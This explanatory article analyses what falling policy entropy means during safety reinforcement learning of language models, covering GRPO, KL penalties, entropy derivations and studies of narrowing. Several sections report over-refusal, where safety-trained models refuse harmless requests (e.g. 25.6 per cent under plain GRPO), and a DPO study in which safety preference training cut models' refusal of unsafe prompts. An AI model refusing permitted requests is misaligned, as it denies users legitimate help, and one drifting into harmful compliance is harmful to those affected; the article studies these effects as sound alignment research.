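# What policy entropy during safety reinforcement learning reveals and hides

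## What policy entropy measures and how safety training uses reinforcement learning

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the words it could produce next. Developers log it while they train a model by reinforcement learning, a method that samples the model's own responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In safety reinforcement learning, or safety RL, the scores favour safe responses, especially to harmful requests. Policy entropy usually falls during this training, and researchers disagree about what the fall means.

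In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) used safety RL to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its safety score on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, rose from 0.37 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its entropy on AttaQ prompts fell from 0.24 to 0.09 bits, measured at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning may change direction. On AIME24, a mathematics contest, entropy at the same words fell from 3.12 to 3.00 bits. The 0.15-bit drop on AttaQ may reflect only the loss of paths to harmful answers, or the model may also have lost some variety among its safe answers, such as different ways to decline, explain, or point someone towards help.

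### From next-token probabilities to policy entropy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. The policy is this rule that turns the text so far into probabilities. Token entropy is the spread of the distribution at a single position t:

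H_t = −Σ p_j log p_j

Here p_j is the probability of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training code tends to use nats, as does the two-line routine in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which recommends logging entropy from the first step. Figures from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same unit.

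Entropy is easier to picture as an effective number of choices, which is 2^H when the entropy H is in bits. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, so the effective number of choices is 2², or 4. If one token has a probability of 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.24 bits and the effective number of choices is 1.18.

The untrained model in the AttaQ experiment was at that level, so it already had little freedom at those words. Safety RL reduced the effective number of choices from 1.18 to 1.06 on harmful prompts and from 8.7 to 8.0 on mathematics. Whether this narrowing looks targeted or even depends on the scale. Entropy fell by over 60 per cent of its starting value on harmful prompts and by about 4 per cent on mathematics. In bits, the two falls are nearly the same, at 0.15 and 0.12, and the effective number of choices shrinks by about 10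 and 8 per cent.

Policy entropy is the average of token entropy over positions, responses and a stated set of prompts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages within each response first and then across responses. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.) *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pools all the tokens, so longer responses count for more. For a 50-token refusal averaging 0.1 bits and a 950-token answer averaging 1 bit, averaging by response gives 0.55 bits and pooling gives 0.96. Safety training often changes response length, so the choice of average can alter the size of the reported fall in entropy.

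### Choices that change the number

The choice of prompts probably affects measured policy entropy the most. Before any safety training, the model that Jia and colleagues studied had thirteen times as much entropy on AIME24 as on AttaQ, a far larger difference than any change from training. Refusals add to such gaps. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared responses to harmful and normal instructions using self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a model's samples share, and found significantly more overlap in responses to harmful instructions. If a model refuses in stock phrases, adding harmful prompts to the test set therefore lowers its measured policy entropy even though the model hasn't changed.

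Entropy also varies with position in the response. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base models with versions that had instruction tuning and training on human preferences, which is general preference tuning rather than safety RL. The tuned models had two to five times fewer effective choices overall, and at the start of a response the number could drop from 12 to 1.2. Entropy also tended to decline over the course of a response in both base and tuned models, so an average over long responses is lower regardless of tuning. Yang and colleagues computed these figures using only the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. The same cut would leave one token in the 97 per cent example above, giving an entropy of zero.

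Measured entropy also depends on whose text the model is reading. Most training logs use the model's own samples. The alternative is teacher forcing, which makes the model follow text from another source and records its probabilities at each step. Jia and colleagues extracted reasoning passages from the untrained model and used teacher forcing to run every version of the model on them. Because the text is held constant, any difference in entropy comes from the model. However, a safety-trained model that refuses in its first sentence might never reach the reasoning it is made to follow, so its entropy there describes a situation that seldom arises in use. When the model's own samples are used instead, entropy can fall merely because the model writes different, more predictable text.

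Entropy can be measured for a single token or for a whole answer. Yang and colleagues explain that, by the chain rule, the expected token entropies along an answer add up to the entropy of the whole answer. A 200-token answer averaging 0.1 bits per token therefore has 20 bits of entropy, equivalent to about a million equally likely texts. Many of those texts may mean the same thing, so some researchers prefer semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures the spread across the groups.

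### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, describe how it works when the goal is safety:

1. The current model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight.
2. A classifier or reward model scores each response. In the simplest scheme a safe response gets 1 and an unsafe one 0.
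3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage: its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With six safe responses and two unsafe ones, the safe ones get +0.58 and the unsafe ones −1.73.
4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one round can usefully move any token's probability, typically to about 20 per cent.
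5. A penalty discourages drift from the reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Training on a high-scoring refusal therefore reinforces its particular wording as well as the decision to refuse, and training on a low-scoring unsafe response makes even its harmless opening words less likely. The penalty and later samples can correct some of this, but the training signal does not separate the harmful branch, the continuation that leads to helping with a harmful request, from the text around it.

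If all eight responses to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. For a model that gives a safe response with probability p, Chen and colleagues give the chance that a group of G responses includes both safe and unsafe ones as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, that chance is 99 per cent at p = 0.5 and 8 per cent at p = 0.99. It is also low when p is near zero, and half of the groups in their preliminary safety RL runs were entirely unsafe. On such prompts only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a term some runs add to reward variety) still act on the model, and the unsafe responses grew more varied in meaning as training went on. So entropy does not have to fall on every prompt during safety RL, and a rise is not always an improvement.

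REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm in the AttaQ experiment, computes advantages differently from GRPO. It samples as few as one response per prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token, and normalises over the whole batch, often a thousand responses or more. A safe response to an easy harmful prompt can then score above the batch average even if the model would have refused every time. REINFORCE++ can therefore keep strengthening refusals that are already near-certain, where GRPO would have stopped.

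Implementation details also affect entropy. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) traced part of the fall in entropy during training on reasoning and tool-use tasks to 16-bit rounding, which distorts the clipping rule.

### Safety rewards and the mix of prompts

*AlphaAlign* (2025) defines the goal of safety training as refusing harmful requests and complying helpfully with benign ones. If only refusals of harmful requests are rewarded, a model can succeed by refusing everything, so developers train on both harmful and benign prompts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, use a moderation classifier to score final answers to harmful prompts. The score is 1 minus the highest harmfulness score in any category. On harmless prompts, they average the scores from a general reward model and a language-model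 judge of helpfulness. Unusually, their method also rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues reward only safety on harmful prompts. On benign prompts, they use the lower of the safety score and the mean of the safety, utility and honesty scores, so that a safe but useless reply receives little reward.

These details determine how far the effects of training spread. Plain GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model cut harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 52 to 19 per cent, but raised over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues' full method, which adds safe example responses and an extra KL penalty on benign prompts only, kept over-refusal at 0.4 per cent. On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO raised over-refusal to only 2 per cent.

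Some safety RL experiments don't use a dedicated safety score. Jia and colleagues paired safety-oriented prompts with a general-purpose reward model, so their entropy figures may partly reflect the styles that model rewards. *Safety Instincts* (2025) uses negative entropy as the reward, so training directly targets a fall in entropy. Its rationale is that an already aligned model has low entropy when it refuses harmful requests and high entropy when it complies with them.

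### The policy that the KL penalty aims for

The KL penalty matters here because it determines what an ideal run would leave behind. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

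π∗(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where y is a whole response, R(y) its reward, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason is a balance at the margin. Moving probability towards a better response earns reward, but the penalty grows with the logarithm of how far that response has risen above its reference probability. Nothing more is to be gained once β times that logarithm equals the reward, up to a constant shared by all responses. Solving for the probability gives the exponential. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same form for human-preference rewards and for verifiable ones, so nothing in it is special to safety.

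Two responses with equal reward keep their relative odds. Suppose safe responses score 1, harmful ones score 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of each harmful response relative to each safe one then fall by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, while the safe responses keep their relative odds. Entropy falls even though this suppression is purely targeted. For example, if a model starts with four equally likely responses and two are harmful, its entropy drops from 2 bits to about 1 bit, while both safe responses remain equally likely.

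Real training departs from this ideal in at least two ways. First, reward models give graded scores, and the exponential magnifies small differences. At β = 0.01, if one refusal scores 0.05 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 150. Kim and Kumar set the coefficient at 0.001, but GRPO rescales rewards, so one cannot use that value directly in the formula. Second, a real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then leads the optimiser to whichever reachable policy succeeds most often, no matter how much of the reference model's variety that policy discards. Without any penalty the formula no longer applies, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the top-scoring texts. Hao and colleagues omit the penalty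 in their training on mathematics and code.

### Three readings of the fall

Policy entropy is related to diversity, calibration and exploration. Diversity is how much repeated responses to the same prompt differ from one another. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Exploration is the sampling of varied attempts during training, which produces new responses to reward. Exploration can run out quickly. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with GRPO, policy entropy dropped from about 0.25 to almost zero, falling most sharply in the first 50 steps. An entropy collapse is a fall so steep that repeated samples become nearly identical.

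Jia and colleagues interpret the drop in entropy on harmful prompts as targeted suppression, in which training suppressed unsafe lines of reasoning and left the rest alone. Another interpretation is that training narrowed the model's outputs in general, as preference tuning and training on mathematics also do, which harms diversity, calibration and exploration on harmless tasks as well. Others argue that token entropy cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because it measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not which responses became less likely.

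## The case that reinforcement learning narrows the model everywhere

The argument that reinforcement learning narrows a model in general starts from the training algorithm, which represents harm only as a score. The algorithm updates the model in the same way whether the score measures safety, human preference or correct arithmetic. If these updates concentrate probability in mathematics training, they should do so in safety training too, and nothing in them would confine the effect to harmful responses. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and preference tuning, so the argument depends heavily on how well the mechanism carries over to safety.

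### How one update changes entropy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximation for how much entropy changes in one training step. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which proposes a different clipping rule, sets out the same derivation in stages, starting with logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before turning them into probabilities. A token with logit z_a has probability p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b).

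Raising one logit by a small amount δ raises that token's probability by p_a(1 − p_a)δ and lowers the probability of every other token b by p_a p_b δ. Putting these changes into the entropy formula gives the slope of entropy with respect to one logit:

∂H/∂z_a = −p_a (log p_a + H)

The bracket is positive when p_a is greater than e^(−H), with H in nats. *BAPO* (2025), another paper on clipping, uses this threshold to define a high-probability token. Boosting a token above the threshold lowers entropy, and boosting a token below it raises entropy. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives

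ΔH ≈ −Σ p_a (log p_a + H) Δz_a = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The sum is a covariance because the average of log p is −H. The last stage is to fill in how training moves the logits. Under the natural policy gradient, an idealised form of the algorithm, each logit moves by the learning rate η times the token's advantage A, so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and unlikely tokens low ones. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that entropy rises when the covariance between likelihood and advantage is negative and stays the same when it is zero.

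Suppose the first token of a reply to a harmful prompt determines the kind of reply. "Sorry" leads to a plain refusal, "Instead" to a safe alternative and "Sure" to harmful help. Safe replies score 1 and harmful ones score 0. At the start of training, the average score is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.80 nats.

| Opening | Probability p | log p + H | Advantage A | p (log p + H) A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
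| "Sorry" | 0.70 | +0.45 | +0.1 | +0.031 |
| "Instead" | 0.20 | −0.81 | +0.1 | −0.016 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | −1.50 | −0.9 | +0.135 |

The last column adds up to a covariance of 0.150. With a learning rate of 0.1, entropy falls by about 0.015 nats, and nine-tenths of that drop comes from lowering the probability of "Sure", which was already rare.

A model that usually complies might give "Sure" a probability of 0.7, "Sorry" 0.2 and "Instead" 0.1. With the same scores, the covariance is −0.31 and the same step raises entropy by 0.031 nats. The direction of the change depends on whether the rewarded tokens were already common, so safety RL on a compliant model should raise entropy at first and lower it once safe openings dominate.

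In Cui and colleagues' runs on reasoning tasks, the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training. The formula assumes that the logits at each position can change independently, but a real network shares its weights across positions and prompts. It also covers only small steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives the next term, which includes the variance of the advantages. If three tokens are equally likely, the covariance is zero, but any difference in their advantages still lowers entropy. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start from a change to a single logit and extend the analysis to GRPO.

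### Narrowing among safe answers

In the idealised update, "Sorry" and "Instead" have the same advantage, so their logits rise equally and the odds between them stay at 3.5 to 1. Entropy falls only through targeted suppression. The ordinary policy gradient reinforces likely tokens more often because the model samples them more often, so in the version that *CE-GPPO* derives, each logit moves by η times p times A. "Sorry" then gains 0.07η and "Instead" only 0.02η, although both are safe and earned the full reward.

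These differences build up. Repeating the ordinary update in small steps until "Sure" has fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent leaves "Sorry" at about 89 per cent and "Instead" at about 10, whereas targeted suppression would have left them at 77 and 22. Entropy ends at 0.38 nats rather than 0.58, so nearly half of its total fall comes from narrowing among safe openings. This is the clearest reason to expect a reward that concerns only safety to narrow the model generally.

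A KL penalty pulls the two openings back towards their original odds, but developers often set it low or leave it out. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. On that account, the penalty counteracts the pressure without removing it, and developers have to tune it carefully.

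Clipping also affects entropy. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set limit in one round, usually about 20 per cent of its current value. This holds back rare good tokens far more than common ones, since a token at 1 per cent can usefully rise only to 1.2 per cent, while a token at 80 per cent can rise to 96 per cent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. A developer can therefore change the entropy curve of a safety run by changing only these limits, without changing what the run rewards.

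The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the narrowing could spread to prompts outside the training set. In RLVR experiments, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured entropy on the prompts themselves and found that it fell both inside and outside the training domain, but faster inside it.

### Whether better performance has to cost entropy

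Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to their training runs:

R = −a e^H + b

Here R is performance on test problems, H is policy entropy in nats, and a and b are constants. Since e^H is the effective number of choices, performance rises linearly as that number shrinks. At zero entropy, only one choice remains and performance reaches its ceiling of b − a.

Cui and colleagues tested eleven open models from four families, using GRPO and two other algorithms with the KL penalty switched off. Within 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual performance gains. If safety RL followed the same curve, every gain in safety would reduce the variety of the model's outputs, and a model with no entropy left could not become any safer.

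Cui and colleagues themselves limited the fit to runs in which nobody intervenes to protect entropy. Their own remedy, KL-Cov, breaks the pattern by applying a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance, which contribute most to the fall in entropy. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in the verl training library, entropy under KL-Cov was over ten times higher than the baseline's when the baseline's had levelled off. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks still rose, from 38.6 to 40.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-32B.

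Another mathematics experiment gives more reason to think the curve describes only one training recipe. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) raised a model's accuracy from 63 to 76 per cent while its entropy stayed near its starting value. GRPO reached almost the same accuracy with much lower entropy. Zhu and colleagues did not set out to test the curve, but no single curve can fit both results. Entropy often falls when a model improves, but the model can also improve without that fall.

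### Rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones

Zhu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, sampling eight answers to each problem. One version learned only by making correct answers more likely, and another only by making incorrect answers less likely. They then measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, on the MATH test set.

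| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | Starting level |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | Fell quickly and far |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | Stayed near the starting level |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | Fell gradually |

Training on rewards alone and training on penalties alone both improved the accuracy of the model's first answer. After rewards-only training, however, the model could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved within 256 tries. Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the logits. Rewarding a sampled token lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, and penalising the sampled token raises the other logits in the same proportion.

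In the example above, rewarding "Sorry" raises its logit by 0.21η and lowers "Instead" by 0.14η and "Sure" by 0.07η. "Instead", the other safe opening, loses twice as much as the harmful "Sure" because it was twice as likely. Penalising "Sure" lowers its logit by 0.09η and raises both safe openings, "Sorry" by 0.07η and "Instead" by 0.02η.

Averaged over all possible samples, however, the two schemes are identical. The chances of a good and a bad answer add up to one, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. In the example, samples of "Instead" also earn rewards, and counting them makes the average update the same as for penalties. The gap that Zhu and colleagues found must therefore come from how training works in practice, most likely from the small number of samples. If none of the eight samples opens with "Instead", rewarding the rest makes that opening less likely to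 appear in the next round, so chance alone can eliminate a good answer. Training on penalties does not randomly favour some good answers over others, and it stops once the model makes no more mistakes.

For safety, this suggests that rewarding refusals will narrow a model more than penalising harmful answers will. The choice of algorithm matters as much as the sign of the reward. GRPO stops updating the model once all eight responses to a prompt are equally safe, much as penalty-only training does, but REINFORCE++ can keep rewarding refusals that are already nearly certain. Each such reward favours whichever wording the model sampled, which could have caused part of the fall in entropy on AttaQ.

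A developer could also keep the rewards for correct answers but shrink them. When Zhu and colleagues cut their weight to a tenth, the model reached 76.6 per cent on the first try and 96.7 per cent within 256 tries, close to the best result on both measures.

These results may not carry over to safety. Penalties preserve entropy best when the bad answer is common. By the covariance formula, penalising "Sure" at a probability of 0.7 raises entropy by about 0.10η, but penalising it at 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.03η. The mathematics model began with plenty of wrong answers to penalise, whereas a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests gives few harmful answers to penalise. GRPO's disadvantage also varied between models. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 98.2 per cent in 64 tries, about the same as penalties alone at 98.0.

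Penalties also depend on the model's next most likely answers being good. In mathematics, an answer to which the model gives high probability is often right. On a harmful prompt, penalizing one harmful answer may shift probability to another harmful answer.

### Where suppressed probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed how badly this can go wrong when the training data concerns safety. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and widens the gap in probability between the preferred response and the other. DPO needs no reward model and, in its usual form, draws no new samples during training. The gap can widen even as both probabilities fall, so other responses must become more likely. They call this likelihood displacement.

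Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. In a first experiment with single-word answers, researchers gave a small model, OLMo-1B, a statement to agree or disagree with and trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

The cause lies in how a model represents words. Each token has a vector, and the model gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors point the same way as its internal state. Training moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are "No" and "Never", the subtraction cancels what they share, including most of what makes them negative, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

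Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal test, they sampled two responses from the model and labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so they used a general-purpose reward model to pick the preferred one. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, even though the training aimed only to increase refusals and did not reward helpfulness.

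Razin and colleagues scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal states for the two responses. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity prevented refusal rates from dropping. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers tended to have high similarity, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates.

This result is evidence that a safety objective can shift probability to responses its designers never intended, because the shift depends on the geometry of the model's representations. Displacement can spread probability out as well as concentrate it, so the result alone is not evidence of narrowing. DPO also differs from safety RL. Razin and colleagues used responses sampled from the model but fixed the set before training began, so nothing penalised the harmful answers as they became more likely. Safety RL keeps drawing new samples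 and would score those answers as soon as they appeared. It could still shift probability towards responses that the reward does not cover, such as refusals of harmless requests if the training set contains no such requests.

### A narrow target

So far the narrowing has come from the route that training takes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the destination is often narrow too. They start from the exponential formula for the ideal policy, which gives the odds between any two responses:

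π∗(y₁) / π∗(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R₁ − R₂) / β)

At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose a reward model scores two safe refusals 0.9 and 0.8 because the first sounds warmer. Even if the second was originally ten times as likely, the ideal policy makes the first about 2,200 times as likely as the second. At β = 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the multiplier is above 10⁴³. A perfectly trained model would then have one way of refusing, and a better optimiser would bring a real model closer to that result.

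GRPO can amplify small gaps in reward. If four refusals score 0.9 and four score 0.8 because of their tone, the standard deviation is 0.05, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1. This training signal is as strong as the one from a group split evenly between safe and harmful answers. A graded reward can therefore keep narrowing a model's refusals long after the model has stopped giving harmful answers.

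When safe responses earn equal rewards, however, the optimal policy keeps their original odds relative to one another at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a problem because a good answer that was rare before training stays rare, but training did not create that imbalance. With a strict pass-or-fail safety score, any narrowing among safe answers must therefore come from the path training takes toward the optimal policy.

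Their simplest experiment shows how much the course of training can affect the result. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave full reward for either. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model was already more likely to pick. Under the formula, equal rewards cannot cause this loss of variety, and the less likely of two equally good answers never becomes the more likely one. Any run that settled on 2 must therefore have got there by chance during training.

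The evidence from ordinary chat is milder. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on real user prompts, using a general reward model to score the responses, which is preference tuning rather than safety RL. Whether the model narrowed depends on the measure. A measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but diversity in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

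Changing the reward can also widen the target. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of good answers that were originally rare until the ideal policy gave all good answers the same probability. Many runs on the task of picking 1 or 2 then learned to give both almost equally often. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), their summary for a wider audience, notes that an entropy bonus does not solve the problem, because answers with unequal rewards still differ exponentially in probability. This suggests that the narrow target comes from the usual choice of rewards and penalties, which developers could change.

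### Fewer distinct answers after alignment

If training narrows models in general, finished chat models should give less varied answers than the base models they came from, even to harmless questions. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers of at most 40 tokens to each of 200 questions and grouped answers that shared enough of their character sequences. These groups are a rough substitute for the ones used in semantic entropy, which group answers by meaning.

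Ten answers from base Qwen3-14B fell into 9.3 groups on average, and all ten fell into one group for 1.0 per cent of questions. Ten answers from the chat version fell into 3.6 groups on average, and all ten fell into one group for 28.5 per cent of questions. Both versions used the same 4-bit compression, so compression cannot explain the difference. Lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens did not bring the rate below 28.5 per cent.

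To find out which stage of training was responsible, Liu used Zephyr, a chat model with public checkpoints from each stage. Zephyr began as the base model Mistral-7B, which was then trained with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and finally with DPO.

| Stage | Token entropy (nats) | Average groups per ten answers | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 | 9.28 | 0.0% |
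| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.055 | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| After DPO | 0.776 | 8.01 | 4.0% |

Token entropy and the variety of answers both fell at each stage. Liu emphasises that Zephyr kept 66 per cent of its token entropy while its answers collapsed into fewer groups. But it also kept 86 per cent of its groups, so "collapse" is a strong word. About 70 per cent of the fall in token entropy came at the DPO stage, but supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups as much as DPO did.

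These results fit the case for general narrowing, but they provide little evidence about online reinforcement learning. Zephyr never underwent it, and Qwen has not released checkpoints from the separate stages of Qwen3-14B, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each stage contributed to its much larger drop. The one series in Liu's study with a known reinforcement learning stage is Tulu 3, built on Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged 9.46 groups as a base model, 9.02 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.31 after DPO and RLVR together. Only 0.5 per cent of questions ended with a single group, and the change in the number of groups from the base model was not statistically significant.

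The severity of narrowing ranged from 0.5 per cent in Tulu 3 to 28.5 per cent in Qwen3-14B. It was 5.5 per cent in the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0 per cent in that of Mistral-7B, the same as in the base version of Qwen. A range this wide would be hard to explain if aligning a model unavoidably narrowed it. The training recipe appears to matter more than whether a model has been aligned.

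The result also depends on answer length and on how answers are grouped. When Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 to 200 tokens on a subset of 50 questions, the share of questions where all answers from Qwen3-14B's chat version fell into one group dropped from 32 to 8 per cent. Part of the drop occurs because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. When Liu grouped the 40-token answers using models that judge whether one sentence implies another, the usual method for semantic entropy, the rate was 6 to 9 per cent instead of 28.5. Grouping answers by how close they lie in a model's representation of meaning gave higher rates than grouping them by character overlap.

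Narrowing during reinforcement learning is clearer in mathematics. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three related models on 60 AIME problems, with 640 attempts at each. They are Qwen2.5-Math-7B; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fine-tuned version of it that was also the starting model in the AttaQ experiment; and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which added reinforcement learning. Answer diversity fell at both steps, but much further with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned model also solved no more of the problems than the fine-tuned one.

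None of these comparisons isolates safety training. Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences, and Skywork's reinforcement learning was for reasoning. The open models Liu tested rarely refused TruthfulQA questions, and Liu did not filter out the refusals that occurred. Liu expects that in commercial models with stricter safety filters, stock refusals could make responses more uniform, in addition to whatever uniformity preference tuning had already caused.

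## The case that safety training closes only the harmful branches

If every safe response scores 1 and every harmful one scores 0, the ideal policy under a KL penalty keeps the safe responses in their original proportions to one another. Entropy then falls only because harmful branches have closed. Two safety RL experiments offer evidence on whether real training behaves this way, although neither used a pass-or-fail reward.

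### The ideal policy under a pass-or-fail reward

With only two possible scores, the formula for the ideal policy reduces to one equation for the share of harmful responses, which follows from the derivation in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. If the reference model responds harmfully with probability q, the ideal policy does so with probability

q′ = q / (q + (1 − q) e^(1/β))

Suppose a model complies with 30 per cent of harmful requests and β is 0.2. Then e^(1/β) is about 148, and compliance falls to about 0.3 per cent. If the model had three kinds of safe response, the probabilities would change like this:

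| Response to a harmful request | Reference model | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 40% | 57.0% |
| Safe alternative | 20% | 28.5% |
| Explanation of the danger | 10% | 14.2% |
| Harmful help | 30% | 0.3% |

Plain refusals are still twice as common as safe alternatives and four times as common as explanations. Entropy over the four response types drops from 1.85 to 1.40 bits, although every type of safe response has become more likely.

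The formula applies to each prompt separately. On a harmless prompt where all responses earn the same reward of 1, the ideal policy is the reference model. In its pure form, the argument therefore implies no over-refusal and no loss of variety on harmless tasks.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result for correct and incorrect answers. Splitting the KL penalty into two parts shows why. One part penalizes changes in the total share of correct answers, and the other penalizes changes in the proportions among correct answers or among incorrect ones. The reward depends only on the total share, so changing the proportions increases the penalty without increasing the reward.

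This split also limits how much drift targeted suppression can explain. If the reference model responds safely to a prompt 70 per cent of the time, removing all the harmful responses and changing nothing else produces a KL divergence from the reference model of −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. Any further divergence, measured over the whole response, must come from changed proportions within the safe responses or within the harmful ones.

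How safe a model becomes at a given β depends on how often it complied with harmful requests before training. At β = 0.2, a model that began by complying with 90 per cent of them would still comply with 5.7 per cent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing a target share of acceptable responses and calculating β from it. A developer who instead keeps lowering β to remove the last harmful responses runs into the practical problems that make real training differ from the formula.

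### Where training departs from the ideal

The result assumes that the reward depends only on safety, that each update accounts for every response in proportion to its probability, and that training can adjust the responses to each prompt independently. Real reward models also give some styles higher scores, so even the ideal policy is narrower. With eight samples per prompt, training can eliminate a rare safe response by chance.

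The assumption of independence fails because the model uses the same weights for harmful and harmless prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's weights, during supervised safety tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from harmful prompts closely resembled one another, and they resembled the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike prompt more than the gradient for answering it. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore push the model towards refusing look-alikes, even when the training data includes helpful answers to them. The effect can also reach ordinary prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) recorded refusal probabilities of about 10 per cent on normal prompts in the early and middle phases of safety alignment.

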